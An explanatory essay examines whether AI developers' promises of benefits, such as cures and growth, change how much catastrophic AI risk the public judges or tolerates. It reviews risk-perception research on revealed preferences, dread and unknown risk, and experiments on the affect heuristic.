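# How Promised Benefits Shape Public Tolerance for Catastrophic AI Risk

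## What it means to accept a risk for the sake of a benefit

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) promise that it will cure diseases, speed up economic growth, produce scientific discoveries and lengthen lives. Some of these companies also warn that it could kill enormous numbers of people or permanently escape human control. How people weigh the promises against the warnings affects how much risk they will let the companies take. Researchers studied versions of this question for nuclear power, biotechnology and vaccines well before it came up for AI.

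Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and could greatly speed up economic growth. A paragraph later, he warned of cyberattacks, bioterrorism, serious economic disruption and loss of control of AI systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a news column on his warnings, quotes him on casualties "potentially in the millions or more" and on his terror of authoritarian governments armed with AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It notes that some experts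 take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Lawmakers sometimes set the bar far lower. The State of California, in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. (The California statute draws that line by computing power, at more than 10^26 operations in training.)

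Benefit framing means presenting a technology mainly in terms of the good that people expect from it. One example is Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes what the world might look like if everything goes right with AI, although Amodei begins by explaining why Anthropic usually talks more about risks.

### Tolerating a danger and misjudging it

In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained to the general public what it means to tolerate a risk. It means living with the risk to secure certain benefits, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. A tolerated risk is not negligible, and people keep it under review and reduce it further if they can. HSE reserves "acceptable" for a risk that people will take pretty well as it is.

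Tolerance is the willingness to let an activity continue despite judging it risky, so a person who thinks the activity is harmless is not tolerating it.

Whoever sets a single level of acceptable risk must also decide how much a technology's benefits should count. Baruch Fischhoff, who studies how people make decisions about risk, describes the appeal of such a level in *Acceptable Risk*: technologies below it could operate freely, and riskier ones would have to comply or close. Under HSE's tests for industry, the regulator refuses some risks altogether, because they are too great or the outcome is too bad. Other risks are so small that they require no further precaution. For everything in between, the operator must bring the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, and HSE mentions weighing the benefits only for this middle group. Read literally, the scheme rules out some risks however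 large the benefit.

Individuals weigh risks against benefits without a regulator. HSE observes that a woman who wants a child will not change her mind on learning that her chance of dying from having one is on the order of 1 in 10,000.

Surgery makes the arithmetic more explicit. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 patients with a heart condition die within five years if they don't have an operation. If they do, 4 die during surgery and 3 more die later in the five years. A patient who understands these figures could reasonably consent, accepting a 4 per cent chance of dying during surgery to cut the five-year risk of death from 20 per cent to 7. Another patient might agree about the danger but be unwilling to face it before a daughter's wedding next month, and could reasonably put the operation off.

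Now suppose the surgeon talks for half an hour about hill walking and grandchildren, mentions the 4 per cent risk of death once, and the patient goes home believing that the operation kills about one person in a thousand. This patient may sign the same form and do just as well, but the mistake is still harmful. Someone who believes the risk is one in a thousand has little reason to ask whether another hospital loses only 2 patients in 100. And if the true figure had been 25 deaths in 100, this patient might well have signed again, because their estimate follows the surgeon's enthusiasm, whereas a patient who weighed the risk against the benefit would have refused.

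The mistake there was in judged risk, which is how dangerous a person says something is, whatever the true danger. A patient can also make a less obvious mistake, by repeating the 4 per cent correctly when the nurse asks but otherwise never thinking of it. This patient lacks attention to risk, which is how readily a person thinks of a danger and how high they rank it among their concerns. Attention to risk can fall while judged risk stays the same.

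### What a promise can do, and how to tell

A promise of cures from AI could make people more tolerant of catastrophic risk in any of three ways. They might come to believe a catastrophe is less likely. They might still believe it is likely but stop thinking about it. Or they might believe it is likely, think about it, and decide the cures are worth the risk.

Only the last of these resembles the patient who consents to treatment knowing the risks. News that AI may cure cancer is not evidence that people can control it, so it gives no reason to judge the danger smaller. It may even be a reason to judge the danger greater. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, suggests in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that a world in which AI greatly raises growth may also be one in which its existential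 risks are real. An AI too weak to take over anything is probably also too weak to cure most diseases.

The exception is a promised benefit that bears on the danger itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that well-made AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Readers who lower their estimate of the risk because of this claim are at least responding to an argument about the risk.

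The worry that talk of benefits draws attention away from risks has come up inside the AI industry. Amodei wrote in 2024 that companies praising the benefits of AI can look like propagandists, or as if they were trying to distract people from the downsides. Experiments would be needed to find out whether such talk does distract people.

All of these effects can produce the same answer to the simplest poll question, whether AI development should go ahead, so that answer alone doesn't show a researcher which effect is at work. The next example, again with invented figures, compares one reader before and after reading a brochure about medical AI.

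| | Chance of catastrophe, when asked | Mentions catastrophe unprompted | Highest chance the reader would put up with | Wants development to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the brochure | 10% | Yes | 5% | No |
| After, if judged risk fell | 3% | Yes | 5% | Yes |
| After, if attention fell | 10% | No | 5% | Yes |
| After, if tolerance rose | 10% | Yes | 15% | Yes |

A rise in support, by itself, could come from any of the last three rows.

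To show that promised benefits change how risky people think AI is, a researcher needs to randomly assign people to read about the benefits or something neutral, then ask everyone how likely a particular catastrophe is by a particular date. The benefit text has to leave out the danger and the safeguards, because if it mentions them, a lower estimate may be a sensible response to new information. An ordinary survey is weaker evidence, because trust in the companies may lead people both to expect cures and to fear little, without the promise of cures lowering their estimates.

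Attention is harder to measure, because a question about extinction puts extinction in the respondent's mind. The researcher has to first ask what comes to mind about AI, or have people rank their concerns, and only then raise the catastrophe. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) lists question order and wording among the things that make surveys on AI hard to interpret. If fewer people mention catastrophe unprompted after reading about the benefits, but their estimates of the risk stay the same when asked, the text has shifted their attention without changing how large they judge the risk to be.

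To measure tolerance, a researcher needs to know how dangerous a person thinks an activity is as well as whether they would accept it. One way is to ask for the highest chance of catastrophe at which the person would still go ahead, with and without the promised benefit. Another is to give everyone the same chance, say 5 per cent, and vary only the benefit. The second design seems to isolate the effect of the benefit better, but it depends on respondents believing the stated figure. Someone who thinks the chance is nearer zero may agree to go ahead at "5 per cent" without being willing to accept a risk that high.

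Saying yes to a hypothetical is also different from voting for it. Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. They drew on a database of around 1,800 questions from 218 studies, in which the vast majority of the public opinion questions concern what people think. Such questions suit the study of judged risk fairly well, but they leave more doubt about tolerance, which is a matter of what people will allow.

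### Where AI departs from the operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart patient. The comparison captures the weighing of risk against benefit, but it is less accurate about who does the weighing and what they know at the time.

A patient who consents to a treatment accepts its risks only for themselves, whereas a frontier developer that trains a dangerous model exposes everybody, including people who have never used AI and people who would have refused if asked. Older technologies also impose risks on others, on a smaller scale. In HSE's example, a dam endangers the people near it while people further away share the benefits, and some projects move risk from the present to a later generation. Developers' incentives make this problem worse with AI. Bengio and colleagues point out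 that many of the potential harms fall on third parties, so companies have less reason to spend money preventing them. Jones adds that the entrepreneurs designing AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

People who would agree to the risk don't all have the same amount at stake. Someone with an incurable cancer has more to gain from a quick cure than a healthy 20-year-old who can wait ten years for a safer one. A majority that tolerates the risk also imposes it on the minority. HSE found that people want the risks others impose on them to be very low compared with the ones they choose. It concluded that only public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes could settle whether society should run such risks. A poll can inform that process, but it is a poor substitute for each person's consent.

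The surgeon also has records, and so does the regulator. Anyone can check HSE's figure for the chance of death by lightning, 1 in 10 million a year, against past deaths. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes of the kind in question. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention now. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Without a record, it is hard to show that someone has misjudged the risk. The hospital could prove that the patient who believed in one in a thousand was wrong by a factor of forty, but no one can prove a similar error by a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, or at 20. An experiment can establish the narrower point that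 a description of benefits changed people's estimates even though it contained no information about the danger.

A death in surgery is irreversible for the patient, but hospital staff can review what happened and do better with the next case. HSE's notion of tolerating a risk, which requires people to keep the risk under review and continue reducing it, depends on this ability to learn. After extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could apply the lessons to a later case, so all of the review has to happen beforehand, using tests, smaller incidents and argument.

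Surgeons have seen the benefit they offer a patient many times, whereas much of what AI developers promise is a forecast. Amodei said in 2024 that his picture of the upside would unavoidably consist of guesses, though he hoped educated ones. People already use AI to good effect in healthcare, scientific research and education, but these existing benefits are a weak argument for taking a further risk. A hospital that reads scans with an existing model can keep doing so whether or not anyone trains a more dangerous one. The argument for further development has to rest on future benefits such as new cures, which means weighing an uncertain benefit against an uncertain harm.

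The size of the risk is not fixed, either. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a set probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He takes this as a reason to think that careful developers can make the risk very small. It is also a reason the public can give for refusing the risk at its present size. If developers partly control the odds, someone who very much wants the cures is still entitled to ask them to lower the risk first.

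## How researchers measure which risks people accept

One method, called revealed preferences, infers which risks people accept from the risks they already run. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried this in 1969. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had arrived by trial and error at a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, researchers could use accident records and economic data to find out what people were willing to accept.

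Starr's best-known result is that the risk people accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplies the accepted risk by about eight. Starr wrote that the benefits could be "real or imagined". By that reasoning, a company that persuaded people its technology was twice as beneficial could expect them to accept about eight times the risk. Starr also concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.

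Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce Starr's results from his data. Part of Starr's evidence for a cubic relation was that miners' accident rates rose with about the third power of their wages. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work, and the miner would earn that much in a safe job too. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for the work, the relation between risk and the remaining pay was roughly linear. The rest of the evidence came from plotting the risks of various activities against their estimated benefits. In the curves that best fitted Starr's points, risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and about 64 for involuntary ones.

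The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because natural hazards have no benefit. Another point was electric power, which Starr valued at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utilities instead and got about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference in benefit becomes a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary activities. Starr had attached caveats to these results, and Otway and Cohen were partly complaining about readers who treated them as laws.

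Even a better curve would not show that people accept the risks on it. Accident statistics record how many people died, but people act on what they believe about a danger. The statistics don't distinguish a driver who knows the risk and tolerates it from one who thinks driving is ten times safer than it is. Starr saw Americans take up driving as it became safer, and interpreted the level at which the risk settled as the level society judged acceptable. Otway and Cohen pointed out that participation in car travel rose about sevenfold while disposable income rose about fourfold, so perhaps more people could afford a car. Fischhoff adds that people choose between courses of action, whose consequences may include risks. Someone who drives home has accepted the drive given the alternatives, and might well take a safer route if it had few drawbacks. When a risk is involuntary, people may not have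 made any choice for researchers to interpret.

### Asking people directly

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The participants came from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon. The study was an early example of the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers study risk perception by having people rate many hazards on numerical scales.

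In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the procedure and described it in detail. Some participants judged only risks and others only benefits. Those judging risks considered the chance of dying from each activity, ranked the 30 activities, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. Those judging benefits used the same method but considered everything an activity contributes, including jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and ignored its dangers.

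Participants then said whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. Those who thought it was too high said how many times safer the activity should be, and those who thought it could be riskier said by how much. The researchers divided the judged risk by this factor to get an acceptable risk level. For example, if a technology scores 50 for risk and people want it to be eight times safer, its acceptable risk is about 6.

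Existing risks and benefits had little systematic relation to each other. Half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40 per cent that its risk was about right, and 10 per cent that it could be riskier. If society had already found the best balance of risk and benefit, as Starr assumed, far fewer people should have wanted to change it.

When the researchers replaced existing risks with acceptable ones, a positive correlation with benefit appeared, at 0.42 among participants who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls steadily as the other rises.) To see how the adjustment can produce this, suppose smoking and surgery both score 50 for risk, but people want smoking to be ten times safer and surgery only twice as safe. The acceptable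 risk is then 5 for smoking and 25 for surgery, so the more useful activity has the higher acceptable risk.

Slovic and colleagues took results like these as support for Starr's general claim that people tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities. The support is modest, because benefit accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in acceptable risk in one group and 10 per cent in the other (the squares of the correlations). Each correlation also rests on only 30 points, because each activity contributes a single average however many people take part. If benefit and acceptable risk were unrelated, a correlation of 0.31 or stronger, in either direction, would still come up by chance about one time in ten with 30 points. A reviewer in Chambers's *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits* (2022), an evaluation of a planned replication, raised the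 same problem, noting that a study with 14 activities could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.68 or more and that recruiting extra participants would not help.

The study's instructions defined an "acceptable" level of risk as one at which more safety would not be worth what people would have to give up for it. Someone who wants cars to be eight times safer may still drive to work every day. In HSE's terms, that person tolerates the risk of driving without finding it acceptable. The study therefore measured how safe people wanted each activity to be, not how much danger they would put up with before wanting to stop it.

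Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in August 2013 with 75 Americans. People put the activities in much the same order as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for benefits and 0.83 for risks, and existing risk and benefit again had no significant relation. But benefit no longer correlated significantly with acceptable risk; the two correlations were −0.19 and −0.12. The share of judgements that an activity should be safer also fell sharply, to about 26 per cent.

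Some of the figures behind this failed replication are strange. Participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer, on average, but thought handguns and smoking were about right. Yet they had judged handguns the riskiest item on the list. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that people now regard all 30 risks as well understood by science. That might explain why participants wanted less added safety overall, but it hardly explains why they wanted more for skiing than for smoking. I would therefore not put much weight on the failed replication, but the original finding was also weak.

 

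### Dread risk and unknown risk

In the last part of the 1978 study, participants rated every activity on nine seven-point scales for features such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it is new and whether it kills many people at once. Several of these scales overlap. For example, when people consider a hazard new, they also tend to think that those exposed to it do not understand it.

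Factor analysis can find such groups. The researcher averages the ratings of each hazard on each scale, then combines the hazard's nine averages into one weighted score, called a factor. The weights are chosen so that this factor accounts for as much of the variation in the ratings as possible. A second factor, uncorrelated with the first, accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for. Fox-Glassman and Weber's loadings appear below, with every scale turned so that a high rating means more of the feature named.

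| Feature of the hazard | Loading on unknown risk | Loading on dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed do not know the risk | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| New | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Science does not know the risk | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Harm comes later | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Causes gut-level dread | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| People exposed cannot control it | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Kills many people at once | −0.18 | 0.85 |
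| Fatal when something goes wrong | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Researchers name each factor according to the scales that load on it. Dread risk covers hazards that people feel are uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. Unknown risk covers those that feel new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood. Together the two factors accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in 1978 and 84 per cent in 2013. The division between them was clearer in later studies than in 1978, when the dread scale loaded about equally on both.

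Slovic and colleagues place genetic engineering, nuclear reactors and radioactive waste high on both dread and unknown risk. Dams and commercial aviation are dreaded but familiar, microwave ovens and antibiotics are unfamiliar but not dreaded, and bicycles are neither dreaded nor unfamiliar. These positions can change. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, though people still rated it as extremely catastrophic.

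Dread is the better predictor of what laypeople want done about a hazard. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier they judge it and the more strictly they want government to regulate it. Experts' risk judgements follow the number of deaths in an average year much more closely than laypeople's do. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. When researchers asked laypeople to estimate annual deaths, their answers were somewhat like the technical estimates, so they evidently meant more than deaths when they called something risky. If people call AI less "risky" after hearing about cures, they may think a catastrophe is less likely, or they may only dread it less. This ambiguity is another reason to ask people for the probability of a specific catastrophe.

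The role of unknown risk is less clear. In 2013, people judged less familiar hazards to be less risky, other things being equal. But the unfamiliar hazards included food colouring and vaccinations, so the result is a poor basis for predicting how people will react to a hazard that is both unfamiliar and dreaded.

### Comparing technologies and comparing people

All of these correlations compare the average ratings of different technologies. A developer who promises cures is trying to change what people think of a single technology, so it is more useful to compare people who see different amounts of benefit in it, or one person's views before and after the promise. These comparisons can give different answers from comparisons between technologies. In this invented example, three people rate four technologies, and each cell gives the risk rating followed by the benefit rating.

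| | Anna | Ben | Carol | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Vaccinations | 1, 9 | 3, 7 | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Handguns | 5, 5 | 7, 3 | 9, 1 | 7, 3 |
| Surgery | 5, 9 | 7, 7 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

Within each row, people who see more benefit see less risk, and the correlation across the three people is −1. The correlation across the four technologies' averages is zero, so a researcher with only the averages would conclude that risk and benefit are unrelated.

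The 1978 study could only compare averages, because no participant rated both the risks and the benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber kept that design. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate both for 24 activities, including nine added to reflect newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. The averages again produced two factors, dread risk and unknown risk. Individual answers gave only modest support for those factors, but people who judged an activity more beneficial showed a very strong tendency to judge it less risky.

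*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which compares how the public and academic experts see AI, also describes the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit as consistent across fields, including gene technology and nuclear energy. Averaging may partly explain why no such relationship appeared in 1978. However, asking the same person to rate both risk and benefit may itself encourage answers that fit together. Only experiments that change what people hear about benefits can show whether one judgement affects the other.

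People may not all think this way. Slovic and colleagues describe an analysis by Tiemann and Tiemann that sorted participants into four groups. The "polarized" group saw highly beneficial activities as low in risk and highly risky ones as low in benefit. A "trade-off" group saw some activities as both very beneficial and very risky. The other two groups leaned towards benefits or towards risks. A promise of cures might lower the risk that people in the polarized group see in a technology, while people in the trade-off group could believe the promise and still think the technology is dangerous.

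The link between dread and judged risk also weakens when researchers compare people rather than hazards. Slovic and colleagues reanalysed answers from 95 laypeople and found a correlation of 0.68 across 30 hazards, but an average of only 0.19 across people rating the same hazard. For nuclear power it was 0.24. Some of the drop occurs because averaging people's answers removes careless responses and differences in how they use a scale. Dread also can't explain why people disagree about a hazard's risk if they all dread it equally. Still, the weaker correlations suggest that someone who dreads AI more than a neighbour does won't necessarily judge it much riskier.

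Katherine Fox-Glassman, a reviewer in Chambers's evaluation, also pointed out that people may judge risks by lives lost and benefits by money, or think of risks to those exposed and benefits to everyone. Researchers can still correlate the two ratings despite this difference in units, but they can't claim that a technology's benefits exceed its risks unless participants have learned to rate both on a common scale. The same caution applies to surveys that compare AI's benefits with its risks.

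Rating scales also don't measure whether people think of a risk unprompted. Slovic and colleagues cite an open-ended survey about hazardous industrial facilities in which nobody mentioned future generations, although people expressed concern about them when asked to rate it on a scale.

### Where AI falls on the scales

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence, on the nine scales. Across this much larger set, one component was dominant. It correlated at 0.82 with how risky people judged things to be, and it combined dread and fatality with some of the newness and lack of knowledge that earlier researchers had assigned to unknown risk. If that is right, placing AI on two separate axes may be more precise than the ratings justify.

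"Artificial intelligence" is also a broad item to rate. One person may think of a chatbot and another of a system that nobody can switch off, so an average rating for AI in general doesn't show how people regard catastrophic AI risk. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the psychometric approach to the public's views of AI's risks and benefits, but a general risk rating has the same limitation. Much of the other research concerns more ordinary harms. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for specific tasks, found that studies concentrate on health, consumer behaviour and finance, and that familiarity, trust and privacy are among the main influences on how risky people think it is. It also found little systematic research on how people form these perceptions.

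The definition of catastrophic AI risk suggests that it belongs near nuclear power as people saw it in 1978. Such a catastrophe would kill huge numbers of people or leave them permanently without control, and most of those exposed would never have agreed to it. These are features of dread risk. The technology is also new and experts disagree about the danger, which points towards unknown risk as well. This placement is only an inference from the definition, and people could rate the specific catastrophe differently.

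Even the two factors may not hold for a single hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied the nine scales to Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatality consistently went together, but for two of these four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Researchers studying AI could check whether people who feel they have no say in its development also dread it, or whether these are separate concerns that a promise of benefits would affect differently.

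If catastrophic AI risk combines dread with the unknown, small accidents could strongly affect how people see it. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to consider an accident that killed one or two people, for each of 30 hazards, and to rate how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents. The dread and unknown factors together had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings. A minor failure in a technology people dread and do not understand can make them think the whole technology is more dangerous than they had supposed, whereas they learn little about the danger of buses from one that skids on ice.

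## How information about benefits changes judged risk

People who see more benefit in a technology tend to see less risk in it. This inverse relationship is odd because benefit and harm are separate matters. Driving, for example, is useful and can also be fatal. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggest that in reality risk and benefit probably rise together across activities. A very beneficial activity may be safe or dangerous, but society would ban one that was both dangerous and useless, so the dangerous activities that remain should mostly be useful. This is close to Starr's assumption that society had already sorted its activities by trial and error. Cigarettes are an awkward case for both arguments because they are dangerous and have little benefit, yet remain legal.

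Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, connected the pattern to people's overall opinion of an activity. Participants rated activities such as using pesticides on scales from good to bad and from nice to awful. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it tended to do the opposite.

The affect heuristic is the hypothesis that people infer both risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling about a thing. Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, call this feeling a "faint whisper of emotion", much milder than fear. Someone judging the risk of pesticides could go through everything they know about them, but consulting the feeling is quicker. If they also judge the benefits by that feeling, a good feeling will make the risk seem low and the benefits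 high, and a bad feeling will do the opposite.

The 1994 ratings fit this hypothesis, but they also fit others. People may like pesticides because they have already concluded that pesticides are useful and safe. Finucane and colleagues add that people may subtract the benefit from the risk and report what is left. For example, a patient who calls an operation "not very risky" may mean only that it is worth having.

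### Judging in a hurry

If people rely on feelings because feelings are quick, they should rely on them more when they are short of time. Finucane and colleagues tested this on 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia, who rated 23 items, including bicycles, alcohol and nuclear power plants, on seven-point scales. Each student rated the whole list once for risk and once for benefit, in either order, so that nobody rated an item's risk and benefit together. About half the students had no time limit. The others saw a countdown, and after 5.2 seconds the computer beeped until they answered.

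For each item, the researchers then correlated the students' judgments of risk and benefit. The average correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it, and 19 of the 23 items had a more negative correlation when time was limited. The correlation for alcoholic drinks changed the most, from 0.07 to −0.71. For nuclear power it went from −0.07 to −0.30, and neither figure was statistically significant.

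Each of these correlations comes from fewer than 30 people, and the time pressure was mild. Students under time pressure spent about 101 seconds on their risk ratings and the others about 127, a difference of roughly one second per item. Hurrying would also make people rely more on other shortcuts, such as assuming that useful things are usually safe. The experiment is decent evidence that people connect risk and benefit more closely when they think less, but it doesn't show that feelings are the reason.

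### Reading about one and changing the other

The second experiment in the same paper is closer to what happens when a developer promises cures. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each student to texts that presented the benefit as high, the benefit as low, the risk as high or the risk as low.

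In the high-benefit text, students read that nuclear power needs no imported oil, can supply almost unlimited electricity and would help the economy grow. The low-benefit text described nuclear power as a small source of electricity that solar power, wind and energy conservation could replace. Neither of these texts discussed safety. The high-risk text covered Chernobyl and radioactive waste, while the low-risk text covered the industry's safety record and the federal regulators at every plant.

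If people's judgements of risk and benefit come from the same feeling, a text about either should change both judgements. Someone who judges risk and benefit separately should change only the judgement the text is about.

The four kinds of text and three technologies gave 12 average results, 10 of which went the way the affect heuristic predicts. After the low-risk text, for example, the judged risk of nuclear power fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and its judged benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Both exceptions came from the low-benefit text, for nuclear power and for food preservatives. But among individual answers, the judgement that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction in only 34 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 44 per cent, and moved the opposite way in 22 per cent.

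Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance and corrected a weakness in the original statistics, which had treated one person's answers about three technologies as answers from three people. The table gives the four predictions and the average change they found, in points on a scale from 1 to 10.

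| What people read | Expected feeling | Predicted effect on the other judgement | Change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit is high | Better | Judged risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Worse | Judged risk rises | −0.14 |
| Risk is high | Worse | Judged benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Better | Judged benefit rises | +0.74 |

Someone who had rated the risk of nuclear power at 7 would, on average, rate it at about 6.4 after reading about its benefits. The change is small, but the text was only a few sentences long and contained no information about accidents or safeguards.

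The 0.62-point drop in judged risk may overstate the effect of the praise, because none of the four groups read a neutral text. Judged risk also fell slightly among people who read that the benefits were low, so perhaps it falls a little whenever people rate a technology twice. The 0.48-point difference between the high-benefit and low-benefit groups is a safer measure. Both groups rated everything twice, so repetition can't explain it.

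The equivalent difference for the risk texts is 1.75 points, more than three times as large. The benefit texts were still convincing. After adjustment for people's earlier ratings, judged benefit differed by about 2.3 points between the high and low benefit texts, and judged risk differed by about 2.8 points between the high and low risk texts. So each point of difference in judged benefit came with about 0.2 points in judged risk, while each point in judged risk came with about 0.6 points in judged benefit.

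A frontier developer's warning of catastrophe may therefore make people doubt its promised cures more than the promise of cures makes them doubt the catastrophe. However, the experiment doesn't show what happens when people hear both together, as Amodei's readers do. Efendić and colleagues gave 192 people in the UK information about both risk and benefit, but left this group out of the analysis because its answers could not be used to test the inverse relationship.

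Participants gave their second ratings immediately after reading, so nobody knows whether the change lasted until the next day. The experiments also measured only judged risk and judged benefit, not attention or tolerance. Someone who judges nuclear power less risky may become more willing to accept a new reactor, but neither experiment tested this.

None of the three technologies threatens human extinction, either. People might hold firmer views about extinction than about food preservatives, or they might have thought about it so little that a few sentences would change their answers a lot. The relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit is stronger for some topics than others. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey on unlawful file sharing, found a correlation of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books, so perceived benefit accounted for only 2 to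 4 per cent of the variation in perceived risk.

### When a promise is deflated

The replication suggests that judged risk may not rise when judged benefit falls. People who read that a technology had little benefit judged its benefit considerably lower, but they did not judge its risk higher. Suppose a company announces that its AI will cure most cancers, and the public comes to see the AI as less risky. If the company admits two years later that the AI will mainly help hospitals with paperwork, people could stop expecting a cure but still judge the AI safer than they did before the announcement. Reversing that change would probably require talking about the danger itself.

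This goes somewhat beyond the experiment, in which no participant read a promise and then a retraction. A broken promise also differs from the low-benefit text, which described the modest output of nuclear power itself. When a company promises a cancer cure that never arrives, the failure reflects on the company, and people who stop trusting it may judge its technology riskier for that reason.

The missing neutral group is a problem here too. If rating a technology a second time lowered judged risk by 0.38 points regardless of what people read in between, the two texts would have had equal and opposite effects, with the high-benefit text lowering judged risk by a further 0.24 and the low-benefit text raising it by 0.24. There is no particular reason to expect a drift of exactly that size, but even a smaller one would make the asymmetry less striking. In the 2000 experiment, the low-benefit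 text also did not have the expected effect for two of the three technologies, but that experiment had no neutral group either.

Efendić and colleagues offer several explanations for the asymmetry. News that a technology is not very useful may be too dull to change how people feel about it, or people may pay more attention to information about risks than to information about benefits. People may also sense that technologies with little benefit are seldom very dangerous.

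If people reason in that last way, they would be right not to raise their estimate of the risk when AI fails to deliver a promised benefit, because an AI that can't find cures is probably also less able to escape human control.

### Whether feelings produce the effect

Slovic and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write, in their article on affect, that the two experiments from 2000 demonstrate that affect directly influences judgement and is not just a response to earlier analysis. Neither experiment measured how students felt about the technologies, and Finucane and colleagues themselves wrote that their methods did not rule out deliberate reasoning. Efendić and colleagues likewise say that their replication gives no direct evidence that feelings link the two judgements.

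Readers may have inferred the risk from the benefit, although Finucane and colleagues thought this would be difficult because each text covered only one of the two. The high-benefit text on nuclear power began by claiming many advantages over other ways of producing electricity, and a reader could reasonably assume that safety was one of them. It also said that nuclear power already produced a substantial proportion of American electricity. A reader who seldom hears of deaths from reactor accidents might conclude from this that reactors are fairly safe.

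Another possibility is a halo effect, in which people who have a good overall impression of something credit it with other good qualities. Finucane and colleagues compare their results to this effect. But the impression need not be a feeling, since a person might have a settled, unemotional opinion that nuclear power is sensible policy and answer every question about it accordingly.

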